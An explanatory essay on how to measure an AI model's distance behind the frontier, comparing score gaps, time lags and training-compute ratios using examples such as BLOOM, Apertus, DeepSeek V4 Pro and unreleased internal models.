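# Measuring how far an AI model sits behind the frontier of its time

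## What it means for a model to be behind

A language model is a computer program that answers written requests with text, code or worked solutions. At any date a handful of these models are the best available, and researchers call that group the frontier. They describe other models by their distance from it, saying for example that one is "six months behind" or "used a hundredth of the compute". Governments and research groups use such figures for planning, but the figures often conflict. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, about two months behind, while CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it about eight months behind. The choice of tests explains part of the difference, but "behind" also has several meanings. It can mean that a developer spent less on a model, that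 the model scores lower, or that it reached the same score later.

### Training and compute

A language model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed set of calculations that use them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training sets the parameters. *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (2022), a statement from GENCI, the French public body that funds supercomputing, explains the process for the model BLOOM. The program predicts the next word of a text, compares its prediction with the real word, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. In a shorter stage, post-training, they train the model to follow instructions and work through problems. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company made DeepSeek V4 Pro by first training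 separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then training a single model to imitate them all.

Developers count training text in tokens. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a character or a byte (Le Scao, Fan et al., *BLOOM*, 2022). Recent models train on tens of trillions of tokens.

Headlines most often report a model's parameter count, which is a poor guide to how much work went into the model. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on any one token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them on each token. The Swiss model Apertus has 70 billion and uses all of them on every token, so it does more arithmetic per token than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is more than twenty times its size.

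A better measure of the work is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A "petaflop", by contrast, is usually a speed, which SiliconANGLE (2022) defines as a quadrillion calculations per second. A computer running at one petaflop for a day performs 86,400 × 10¹⁵ operations, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, lists GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in March 2023, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The one-petaflop computer would need about 665 years to perform that many operations.

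### Open-weight and closed models

After training a model, the developer decides who gets its parameters, or weights. If anyone can download them, the model is open-weight. If the developer keeps them and lets people use the model only through its own service, the model is closed. The difference affects measurement. CAISI downloaded open-weight models and tested them on servers it controlled, but it had to send requests to an online service to test OpenAI's models.

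Developers of open-weight models often reveal little about their training data beyond the number of tokens, as Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Apertus*. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. If a developer publishes its data and training code, outsiders can work out the training compute and search the data for test questions. With only the weights, they have to guess to some degree at how much compute was used and whether the data included test questions.

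Two models from public supercomputers and two from Chinese companies show how differently a model can stand to the frontier:

- **BLOOM** came out in July 2022. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers that began with the company Hugging Face, trained its 176 billion parameters on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, in a final run of 117 days.
- **Apertus** followed in September 2025 from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They trained the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 graphics processors of the Alps supercomputer in Lugano.
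- **DeepSeek V4 Pro** is an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released as a preview in April 2026, after training it on 33 trillion tokens.
- **GLM-5.2** is the work of Z.ai, a Beijing company that researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). By October its successor, GLM-5.3, led the open-weight models on cyber skills, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records.

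BLOOM and Apertus are open in the fuller sense, with published accounts of their data and training.

### Scores, votes and release dates

Most comparisons between models rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GPQA-Diamond, for instance, contains multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. A model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. SWE-Bench Verified is more like a job. Each of its 489 problems consists of a real software repository and a description of a fault or a wanted change. The model edits the code, and its score depends on how many of the relevant automatic checks the edited code passes.

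Anyone can read the questions of those two tests, including the people who train models. CAISI therefore also uses PortBench, a held-out benchmark, which means its questions are not public. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.

Arena votes don't require an answer key. A visitor to an arena website types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one. The operator calculates an arena rating for each model from many such votes. Some arenas are specialised, and Mozilla cites one where software developers vote blind on code for websites. An arena rating measures which answers people prefer, and those answers may not be correct.

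Both kinds of result apply to a model at a particular setting. DeepSeek's own results use the name "DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max" for V4 Pro with its reasoning effort set to maximum, which makes it write out more reasoning before it answers. It scores higher than V4 Pro at lower effort, with the same parameters. Comparing one model at full effort with a rival at a lower setting therefore partly measures the difference in settings.

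A model's release date is the day people outside the company can first use it, but that day can depend on which people are counted. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports that Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers on 13 June 2026 and released the weights on 16 June. That three-day gap hardly matters, but for OpenAI's o3, Epoch AI lists a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, almost four months later. This gap is as long as many of the delays that people try to measure.

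### Spending, score and time

An invented example shows how the three meanings of "behind" differ. A company releases two closed models, each the best in the world when it was released. A public laboratory releases a third model on the same day as the company's second. All three take the same 100-question test.

| Invented model | Release | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's older model | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 70 |
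| Company's newer model | January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 85 |
| Public laboratory's model | January 2026 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 70 |

The laboratory trained the public model with a hundredth of the compute used for the company's newer model. This fraction is the compute ratio if the newer model also had the largest known training run of its day. The public model scores 15 points lower on the test, which is the score gap. The frontier had already reached the public model's score of 70 points in July 2025, so the lag is six months. A journalist could accurately describe the public model as "a hundred times smaller", "15 points worse" or "half a year late".

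The score gap, the lag and the compute ratio can each change while the other two stay the same. If the company's newer model had scored 72, the score gap would be two points, but the lag would still be six months. If the older model had come out in January 2024, the lag would be two years and the score gap would still be 15 points. Neither change affects the compute ratio. If the laboratory had used 10²⁶ FLOP to reach the same 70 points, it would match the company on compute, but its score gap and lag would not change.

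The same lag in time produces a larger score gap when the best models are improving quickly. If progress stalls, a model can be a year behind and still score almost as high as the best. Epoch AI reports both the lag and the score gap from the same data. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. Eight points is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

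Real models can also differ greatly in training compute and still score about the same. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the US company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, though it labels this figure speculative. Its estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released the following January, is 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one eighty-sixth as much. Kimi K2.5 has an ECI of 148.2 and Grok 4 has 147.4, but the margins of error overlap almost completely, so it is safest to treat the two as about equal. The six months between the releases may explain part of this, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. The Apertus team's design changes, for example, made training 30 to 40 per cent more efficient in small trials.

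### Who asks, and what they need to know

A funder of public computing wants to know what its money bought. French research agencies gave BLOOM computing time worth an estimated €3 million. The Swiss used more than 10 million processor-hours on Alps for Apertus and related models, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. These figures are hard to convert into each other because an hour on a newer chip does more work than an hour on an older one, which is a good reason to compare projects in FLOP. The score gap means little to a funder without the compute ratio. Trailing by 15 points may be a fine result for a model trained with a hundredth of the compute, but not for one trained with the same amount.

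It is less clear that these funders were paying for closeness to the frontier. BigScience did aim at performance "comparable to recently developed systems" (Le Scao and colleagues), but it also wanted a model that worked in 46 human languages and gave access to the many researchers whom cost and secrecy had shut out. Governments that fund their own models want control of data and representation of their cultures, as *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, says in a statement from CSCS (2026) that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without handing them to a commercial provider. Ticino needs to know whether the translations are good enough, and the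 distance to the best model in the world is only indirect evidence of that.

Security agencies want to know how long defenders have to prepare. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Once weights are public, nobody can do these things reliably, and users can remove the safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), therefore treats the gap as "preparation time", the interval between the day a closed model can carry out some kind of cyberattack and the day an open-weight model can do the same. Neither a score gap nor a compute ratio can replace this measure of time. The lag must also be measured in the relevant skill, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results, a gap of 4 to 7 months, to other abilities. A harder problem is that defenders need a forecast,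 and a measured lag describes the past. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI does not treat its earlier measurements as a prediction of when open-weight models will match them.

Researchers also ask whether what they find in one model holds for the best ones. Some safety research requires access to the weights, so in practice outsiders do it on open-weight models. For example, Hernández-Cano and colleagues changed the training method of Apertus to stop it from reproducing its training text word for word, and the change worked even for passages that occurred 128 times in training. It is unclear whether it would work in a model with a hundred times the compute. A benchmark score is little help here, because two models with the same score can have very different sizes and training data. The compute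 ratio is more informative, but it does not settle the matter. Le Scao and colleagues write that performance grows with size "sometimes predictably" and "sometimes suddenly", and experiments on smaller models may miss a sudden change.

For other studies the score matters most, because researchers can't study how a model does something it can't do. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6, a closed model from the US company Anthropic, up to about step 11 and then stalled. A researcher studying how models behave in the later stages of such an attack would have found little to observe in GLM-5.2, however few months behind it was.

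## Which models count as the frontier, and on which date

Any statement that a model is behind needs a frontier to measure from, and the usual way to build one is a running maximum. The analyst picks a measure and a pool of models, sorts the models by release date, and on each day takes the highest score that any of them has reached so far. In symbols, the frontier on day *t* is

F(*t*) = the largest *s*(*m*) among all models *m* in the pool with *r*(*m*) ≤ *t*

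where *s*(*m*) is a model's score and *r*(*m*) its release date. The line can rise or stay flat, but it never falls, because a weaker new model doesn't cancel a stronger old one. The table below applies the rule to ECI scores from Epoch AI, once with OpenAI's premium "Pro" tier in the pool and once without it.

| Release date | Model | ECI | Frontier with OpenAI's Pro tier | Frontier without it |
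|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 153.5 | 153.5 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 / GPT-5.2 Pro | 153.7 / 154.2 | 154.2 | 153.7 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 155.9 | 155.9 |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 156.6 | 156.6 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4 Pro | 156.1 / 157.7 | 157.7 | 156.6 |
| 16 Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 157.7 | 156.6 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 / GPT-5.5 Pro | 158.2 / 159.4 | 159.4 | 158.2 |

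For most of March and April, the leader was GPT-5.4 Pro if the premium tier counts and Gemini 3.1 Pro if it doesn't. Even that is uncertain, because their margins of error overlap almost completely (about 155 to 165 for one and 154 to 165 for the other). Claude Opus 4.7, new in April, did not move the frontier in either case.

### Measure, domain, pool and setting

The leader can be a different model if the measure is training compute. In August 2025 GPT-5 took the top ECI score, but Grok 4 kept the lead on compute. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, also speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a seventh of Grok 4's. A model released that month would be compared with Grok 4 on compute and with GPT-5 on ECI score. The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on held-out benchmarks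 and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

Each domain also has its own frontier. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, 6 to 7 months behind closed models. On a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, open-weight models trailed by about 7 months. Both gaps are longer than the four-month average for general ability, but that average covers January to May, so some of the difference may come from the different dates. A specialised system can also lead its field without appearing on the frontier for general ability. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no ECI score.

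The frontier can be defined by all the world's models, one country's models, or only models of a certain kind. Epoch AI has compared the best Chinese model with the best American one for each day from 2023 to December 2025. The Chinese model trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from 4 to 14 months. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. In the same data, DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, was at the Chinese frontier, within a point of the best Chinese models, but it was well short of the world frontier, 7 points below GPT-5.2. Someone judging Apertus might reasonably compare it only with models whose training data are published.

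Settings are harder to handle because it is unclear which of them make a separate model. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 one ECI score for all its levels of reasoning effort but treats GPT-5.5 Pro as a separate model. Its earlier US–China table gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro a single score. Access to tools can matter more than either choice. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified and applies nine downgrades, such as a cheaper tier, no reasoning and no tools, to reach 9.9 per cent. Only three of the nine steps were measured directly on that test, and each of those three also switches to an older model, so the final figure is an illustration. Still, a frontier score reported without its settings could refer to quite different systems.

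### Announced, restricted and unreleased models

The running maximum assumes that each model has one release date, but OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. The choice of date affects how far behind later models appear. DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out on 1 December 2025, has an ECI of 146.5 in Epoch AI's later table (scores shift a little whenever Epoch AI recalculates them). The first model to reach that level was o3, at 147.3. DeepSeek-V3.2 was seven and a half months behind counting from o3's release, and more than eleven months behind counting from o3's announcement.

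Epoch AI's US–China comparison uses the April date, which seems right for a chart of scores. The score belongs to the version OpenAI released in April, and backdating it to December assumes the model was already as good when OpenAI first showed it. The December date is still useful to forecasters because it shows that OpenAI was close to this level of ability well before customers could buy the model.

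Claude Mythos Preview raises a different problem, because some people had access and most did not. Anthropic described it as its most capable model in its *System Card* (7 April 2026). According to hugobowne, in *Overview*, this was the first system card the company had published without putting the model on general sale. A chart of what the public could use in April 2026 would leave Mythos Preview out, but a chart of what attackers and defenders might face has to include it. AISI did include it in its account of cyber ability.

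Two months later, the frontier for cyber tasks split by level of access. Claude Fable 5 has filters that detect cyber requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tasks, according to Anthropic. Mythos 5, which doesn't have the filters, scores far ahead of both. In such cases, a chart needs separate lines for general and restricted access, each with its own dates.

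Some systems never reach outside users. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the company's description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", with a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company has no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

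Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) gives the only public figure for the size of this lead. The secret model scored 62.8 per cent on CoBench, Anthropic's own test, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. This is thin evidence, because it is a single result on a test that outsiders can't run. Anthropic is also less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer show improvements in its models.

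There is little reason to think Model 2 is unusual. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe staff worries about stronger models inside both companies. Such reports make it very likely that an internal lead exists, but they don't give its size in points or months.

### How much the internal lead adds to a published gap

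A few past delays between a model's development and its public disclosure are known. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay by Buck and Anders on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research, puts the end of GPT-4's pretraining about seven months before its release. That overstates the wait for a finished model, since post-training came after pretraining. The essay also counts ten months of secrecy for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. By contrast, Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview one month after its staff began using the model.

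Buck guesses that inside knowledge is now worth about two and a half months of foresight, and the company staff Buck asked gave similar answers. The estimate covers everything an insider learns, including safety methods and office politics, so it is only a loose guide to how far ahead the models are.

These delays can make the published lag differ from the lag between finished systems. Suppose a closed laboratory had a system at a given score *d* months before the public could use one that good, and the developer of the trailing model held back its own finished model for *e* months. If the published lag is *L*, the lag between the finished systems is *L* + *d* − *e*. For example, Epoch AI's average published lag is four months. If the open-weight developer releases its model at once, a one-month delay on the closed side raises the lag to five months, and a delay like GPT-4's raises it to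 nearly eleven.

A score gap needs a different correction from a lag. The lag is measured against a closed model that has since been released, so that model's history may eventually become known. The score gap is measured against the best closed system today, so correcting it requires knowing how capable the laboratories' unreleased models are now. Model 2's 12.5-point lead on CoBench cannot be added to an ECI gap of 8 points, because the scales differ. The internal lead doesn't affect which of two open-weight models is closer to the frontier, since the one with the higher score is closer either way.

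Trends in the lag are more vulnerable to changes in how long laboratories hold models before release. If closed laboratories began to hold every new model for an extra six months, the public frontier would pause while open-weight developers kept releasing models. The published lag would shrink, even though no open-weight model had come closer to the best systems in existence.

Buck and Anders think competition has been shortening the delays, but expect them to lengthen if one company gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives some support for their expectation of longer delays. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly answered the question, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. One expected companies to train a large model,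 keep it, and sell cheaper models trained on its answers. Safety concerns can also delay release. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because the company could not rule out that the model had critical cyber abilities.

### Whether to count only released models

Most published comparisons leave out internal systems, mainly because outsiders can't check them. Anyone can buy access to GPT-5.5, rerun a test and dispute the score. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that even regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. Companies also tend to report results on their own scales. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a modified, in-house version of ECI, and a day after publication it changed the wording to distinguish this version from the public one. If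 comparisons counted claims like these, a company could extend its measured lead by announcing results that nobody outside can check.

The objection to counting only released models is that this understates the true gap. Epoch AI concedes the point and gives it as one of two reasons its four-month estimate may be too low. Leaving out unreleased models matters most to security agencies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises the possibility that an adversary steals an unreleased model, which would then be a threat despite never having had a release date.

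Defenders of the released-only rule can answer that a figure with a known bias is more useful than one that depends on rumour. They can publish the gap to released models, say that the true gap is probably larger, and separately list whatever the laboratories have disclosed. That answer holds up for most purposes, but it only supports requiring that a model can be checked, not that it has been released. AISI, for example, tested Mythos Preview while most people had no access to it. A better rule would admit any model that an independent body has tested, with a note on who could use it at the time. This rule would include Mythos Preview but exclude Model 2.

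### Dating the model that trails

The trailing model needs a date too. The date training ended suits questions about what a developer could build, but many developers don't publish it. For users of an open-weight model, the relevant date is when they can first download the weights. An announcement may come before both dates.

The analyst should date both models by the same event, such as the end of training or release. Suppose a closed model finishes training in March and comes out in September, and an open-weight model of equal ability finishes training the following January and comes out in April. The lag is seven months between releases and ten months between the ends of training. Counting from the closed model's release to the open-weight model's end of training gives four months, which is not the lag in either training or release.

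Several versions of a model may also share a name. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and an improved R1 in May, and their scores in Epoch AI's US–China table differ by 2.4 points.

Academic studies add a further date, because a paper reports on a model as it was when it was tested, and people read the paper for years afterwards. Gringras and Salahshoor audited this delay in a paper posted in May 2026 and revised in September. They found 112,303 candidate records from January 2022 to April 2026 in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. A language model selected 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, such as one in medicine, law or coding. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the best model in the paper with the best one publicly available on the test date.

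The median paper's model was 10.45 ECI points behind the frontier, and the gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication. About one paper in six tested the frontier model itself. The best open-weight models, which are free to download, trailed the frontier by 8 points in early 2026, which means many researchers were using models further behind the frontier than the best free ones.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when testing is assumed to have taken place. Only 18 per cent of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, which gives a median gap of about 10 points. The median rises to 14.84 points if testing is assumed to have happened on the day of publication, and falls to 3.83 if it happened a full year earlier. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and had a scored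 model, the median was 3.52, but these papers may not be typical, since medical researchers state the date far more often than researchers who test coding. The 10-point figure is therefore a weak estimate. The evidence that the gap is positive and growing is much firmer, because both findings held under every delay they tried and on two other capability scales.

Moving one release date by a single day lowers one of the audit's medians from 12.63 points to 8.54. That median is for how far a tested model stood below a better one from the same family, counting only pairs released within 90 days of each other. In most of the 4,014 papers in that comparison, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The version dates used in the audit put those two models exactly 90 days apart, but OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 is one day earlier, which disqualifies the pair.

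In papers published in the first quarter of 2026, the best model tested was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The audit estimates that about half of all abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at some diagnosis may therefore be reading about a two-year-old model. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions a newer model would overturn.

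## Training compute as a ratio to the largest known run

Some comparisons use training compute, the amount of arithmetic that went into training a model, instead of test scores. The compute ratio is a model's training compute divided by that of the largest known run on the day the model came out. Training compute is hard to count because many developers don't publish a total, and two totals can cover different work.

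### Two ways to count operations

One method starts from the size of the model and the amount of text. When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

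Le Scao and colleagues give BLOOM 176.247 billion parameters and 366 billion training tokens, so its final run took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

This shortcut leaves out some computation, mainly attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the same passage. For Apertus, the shortcut gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used a short program to add up all the major operations and got 6.74 × 10²⁴, 7 per cent more. Attention accounts for nearly all of the difference.

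For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula includes only the active parameters, those the model uses on each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over thirty times too much.

The other method starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

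Utilisation is the chips' average speed as a fraction of their peak speed. BLOOM's run took 1,082,990 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, each of which can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. Le Scao and colleagues report 156 trillion in their fastest configuration, half the peak. At that speed throughout, the run would have come to 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the 3.9 × 10²³ from the first method. The two methods agree if average utilisation was about 32 per cent. The average speed was lower than that of the fastest configuration, and part of the measured speed may have been repeated work, since training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later.

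The two methods agree better for Apertus. At full scale each chip processed 723 tokens a second, so 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million chip-hours. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report around 6 million for the main run. The implied utilisation is again about a third.

Estimating compute from parameters and tokens is usually more reliable when the developer has published both, because nobody has to guess the hardware utilisation. For closed models, outsiders may have only information about the hardware. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the chips and the length of the run.

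### What a count includes

Both formulas describe a single training run, but a modern model is the product of many. Which runs to count matters legally in the EU, where the AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what to count.

As a general rule, developers should count all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities. That covers pretraining, post-training and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, unless the data are publicly accessible. Developers may leave out:

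- safety tests and other evaluations
- experiments that only taught the staff something
- the training of separate models that grade answers
- the training of "parent" models whose output the new model learns to imitate

The guidelines don't mention abandoned runs by name. They presumably count as experiments, unless the developer reuses the weights.

These rules could decide whether DeepSeek V4 Pro crosses the threshold. Its pretraining took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the limit, so even a modest amount of post-training would put the total over. But on a plain reading, the specialist models that V4 Pro learned to imitate are parent models, and the company could leave their training out.

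Estimates only have to be accurate to within 30 per cent. The two figures for BLOOM differ by more than that, so a developer who used the best speed as the average would produce an estimate outside the margin.

Reinforcement learning compute is the hardest part to count. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Most of the compute goes into generating those attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of the six used in pretraining. The chips also run further below their peak speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning (their appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent for the latter). A million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip yields 8.9 × 10²³ FLOP at 25 per cent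 utilisation but only 3.6 × 10²³ at 10 per cent. An analyst who applies the pretraining figure to all of a company's chip-hours will overstate the total.

Even a complete count covers only a small part of what a company spends on research computing. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up 9.6 per cent of spending on R&D compute at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40 per cent of its training total is a rough estimate for one video model. Final runs probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

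The public projects seem to have put a larger share of their computing into the final run than frontier companies do. Apertus's main run took about 6 million of the more than 10 million chip-hours that the Swiss team used for it and related models. BLOOM's final run caused about 37 per cent of the project's carbon emissions, which is only a loose guide to its share of the compute. If frontier companies do use a much larger share for experiments, the gap in total research computing is wider than the compute ratio suggests. It would be six times as wide if final runs took 60 per cent of the total at public projects and 10 per cent at frontier companies.

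### BLOOM and Apertus against the largest runs

When BLOOM came out in July 2022, the largest known run was PaLM, which Google had released that April. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists PaLM at 540 billion parameters, 780 billion tokens and 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the shortcut formula gives the same total. For Apertus, the comparison is with Grok 4, which Epoch AI calls the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That estimate relies on public statements from xAI that are often vague.

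| | BLOOM | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2022 | September 2025 |
| Training compute | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Largest known run | PaLM, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Compute ratio | 0.15 (about 1/6.5) | 0.013 (about 1/79) |
| Months behind, from the growth rate | 14 | 33 |
| Months behind, from the date | 9 or 10 | 30 |

The table uses the shortcut for Apertus, for consistency with BLOOM and PaLM. The fuller count would make the ratio 1/74 and reduce the 33 months by about half a month.

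The last two rows convert the ratio into time. The growth-rate row relies on Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Let *R* be the largest run divided by the model's own compute, and let *g* be the yearly growth factor. In *t* years the frontier grows by a factor of *g* to the power *t*. Setting that equal to *R* and solving for *t* gives

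*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*

For Apertus, *R* is about 79, so *t* = 4.37 / 1.61, or 2.7 years. At this growth rate, a tenfold gap in compute corresponds to a lag of about 17 months.

The estimated lag depends on the growth rate *g*, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, which puts Apertus 29 to 38 months behind. The growth rate may also change. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects run length to reach its economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If growth then slowed to threefold a year, a ratio like Apertus's would correspond to a lag of four years.

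The date row shows when the largest known run first exceeded the model's compute, so calculating it doesn't require a growth rate. For Apertus, that date is March 2023, when GPT-4 came out at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 30 months before Apertus.

BLOOM's date is less clear. The first run above BLOOM's compute in Epoch AI's list of training runs is Google's FLAN, from September 2021, at 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure looks doubtful because FLAN is the same size as Google's LaMDA, which the same list puts at only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The next candidate is Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, a month later. The table gives "9 or 10" for BLOOM because either run could be the first to exceed its compute.

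A small change in compute can also cause a large jump in the date. GPT-3, trained with 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, appeared in May 2020, and the largest known run hardly grew for the next 15 months. BLOOM used about a quarter more compute than GPT-3. If it had used slightly less than GPT-3, the date method would have put it 26 months behind, while the growth formula's estimate would have changed by less than two months.

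The growth formula has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't account for the age of the largest known run. DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 1/52 of Grok 4's compute, which the formula converts to a lag of 29 months. The date method gives 37 months, counting from GPT-4 to April 2026. Most of the difference arises because Grok 4 was already nine months old by then and was still the largest known run.

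Neither method is clearly better. The formula works better during steady growth, while the date works better when the record has stood for a long time. When their results differ by many months, as they do for DeepSeek V4 Pro, giving both is more honest.

### Does less compute mean less capability?

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag in training compute greatly overstates its lag in ability. The model is 29 to 37 months behind on compute, but test-based estimates put it only about eight months behind (CAISI) or two months behind (yaroslavvb).

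The ECI data from Epoch AI contain sharper cases.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

The growth formula converts the 86-fold gap in compute between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 into a lag of 33 months. Yet Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4's score less than seven months after Grok 4 came out.

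Those seven months can't be the main explanation. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out 16 days after Grok 4. It used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute and scored within two points of it, well inside the margins of error.

Part of the explanation is that Grok 4 seems to have gained unusually little from its training compute. GPT-5 scored higher with far less, though both compute figures are speculative. Kimi K2.5's training compute is 86 times smaller than Grok 4's but only 11 times smaller than GPT-5's. The largest known run is a poor proxy for the best model when its developer used the compute badly.

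An elevenfold gap between models with similar scores still needs explaining, and there are at least four possible causes.

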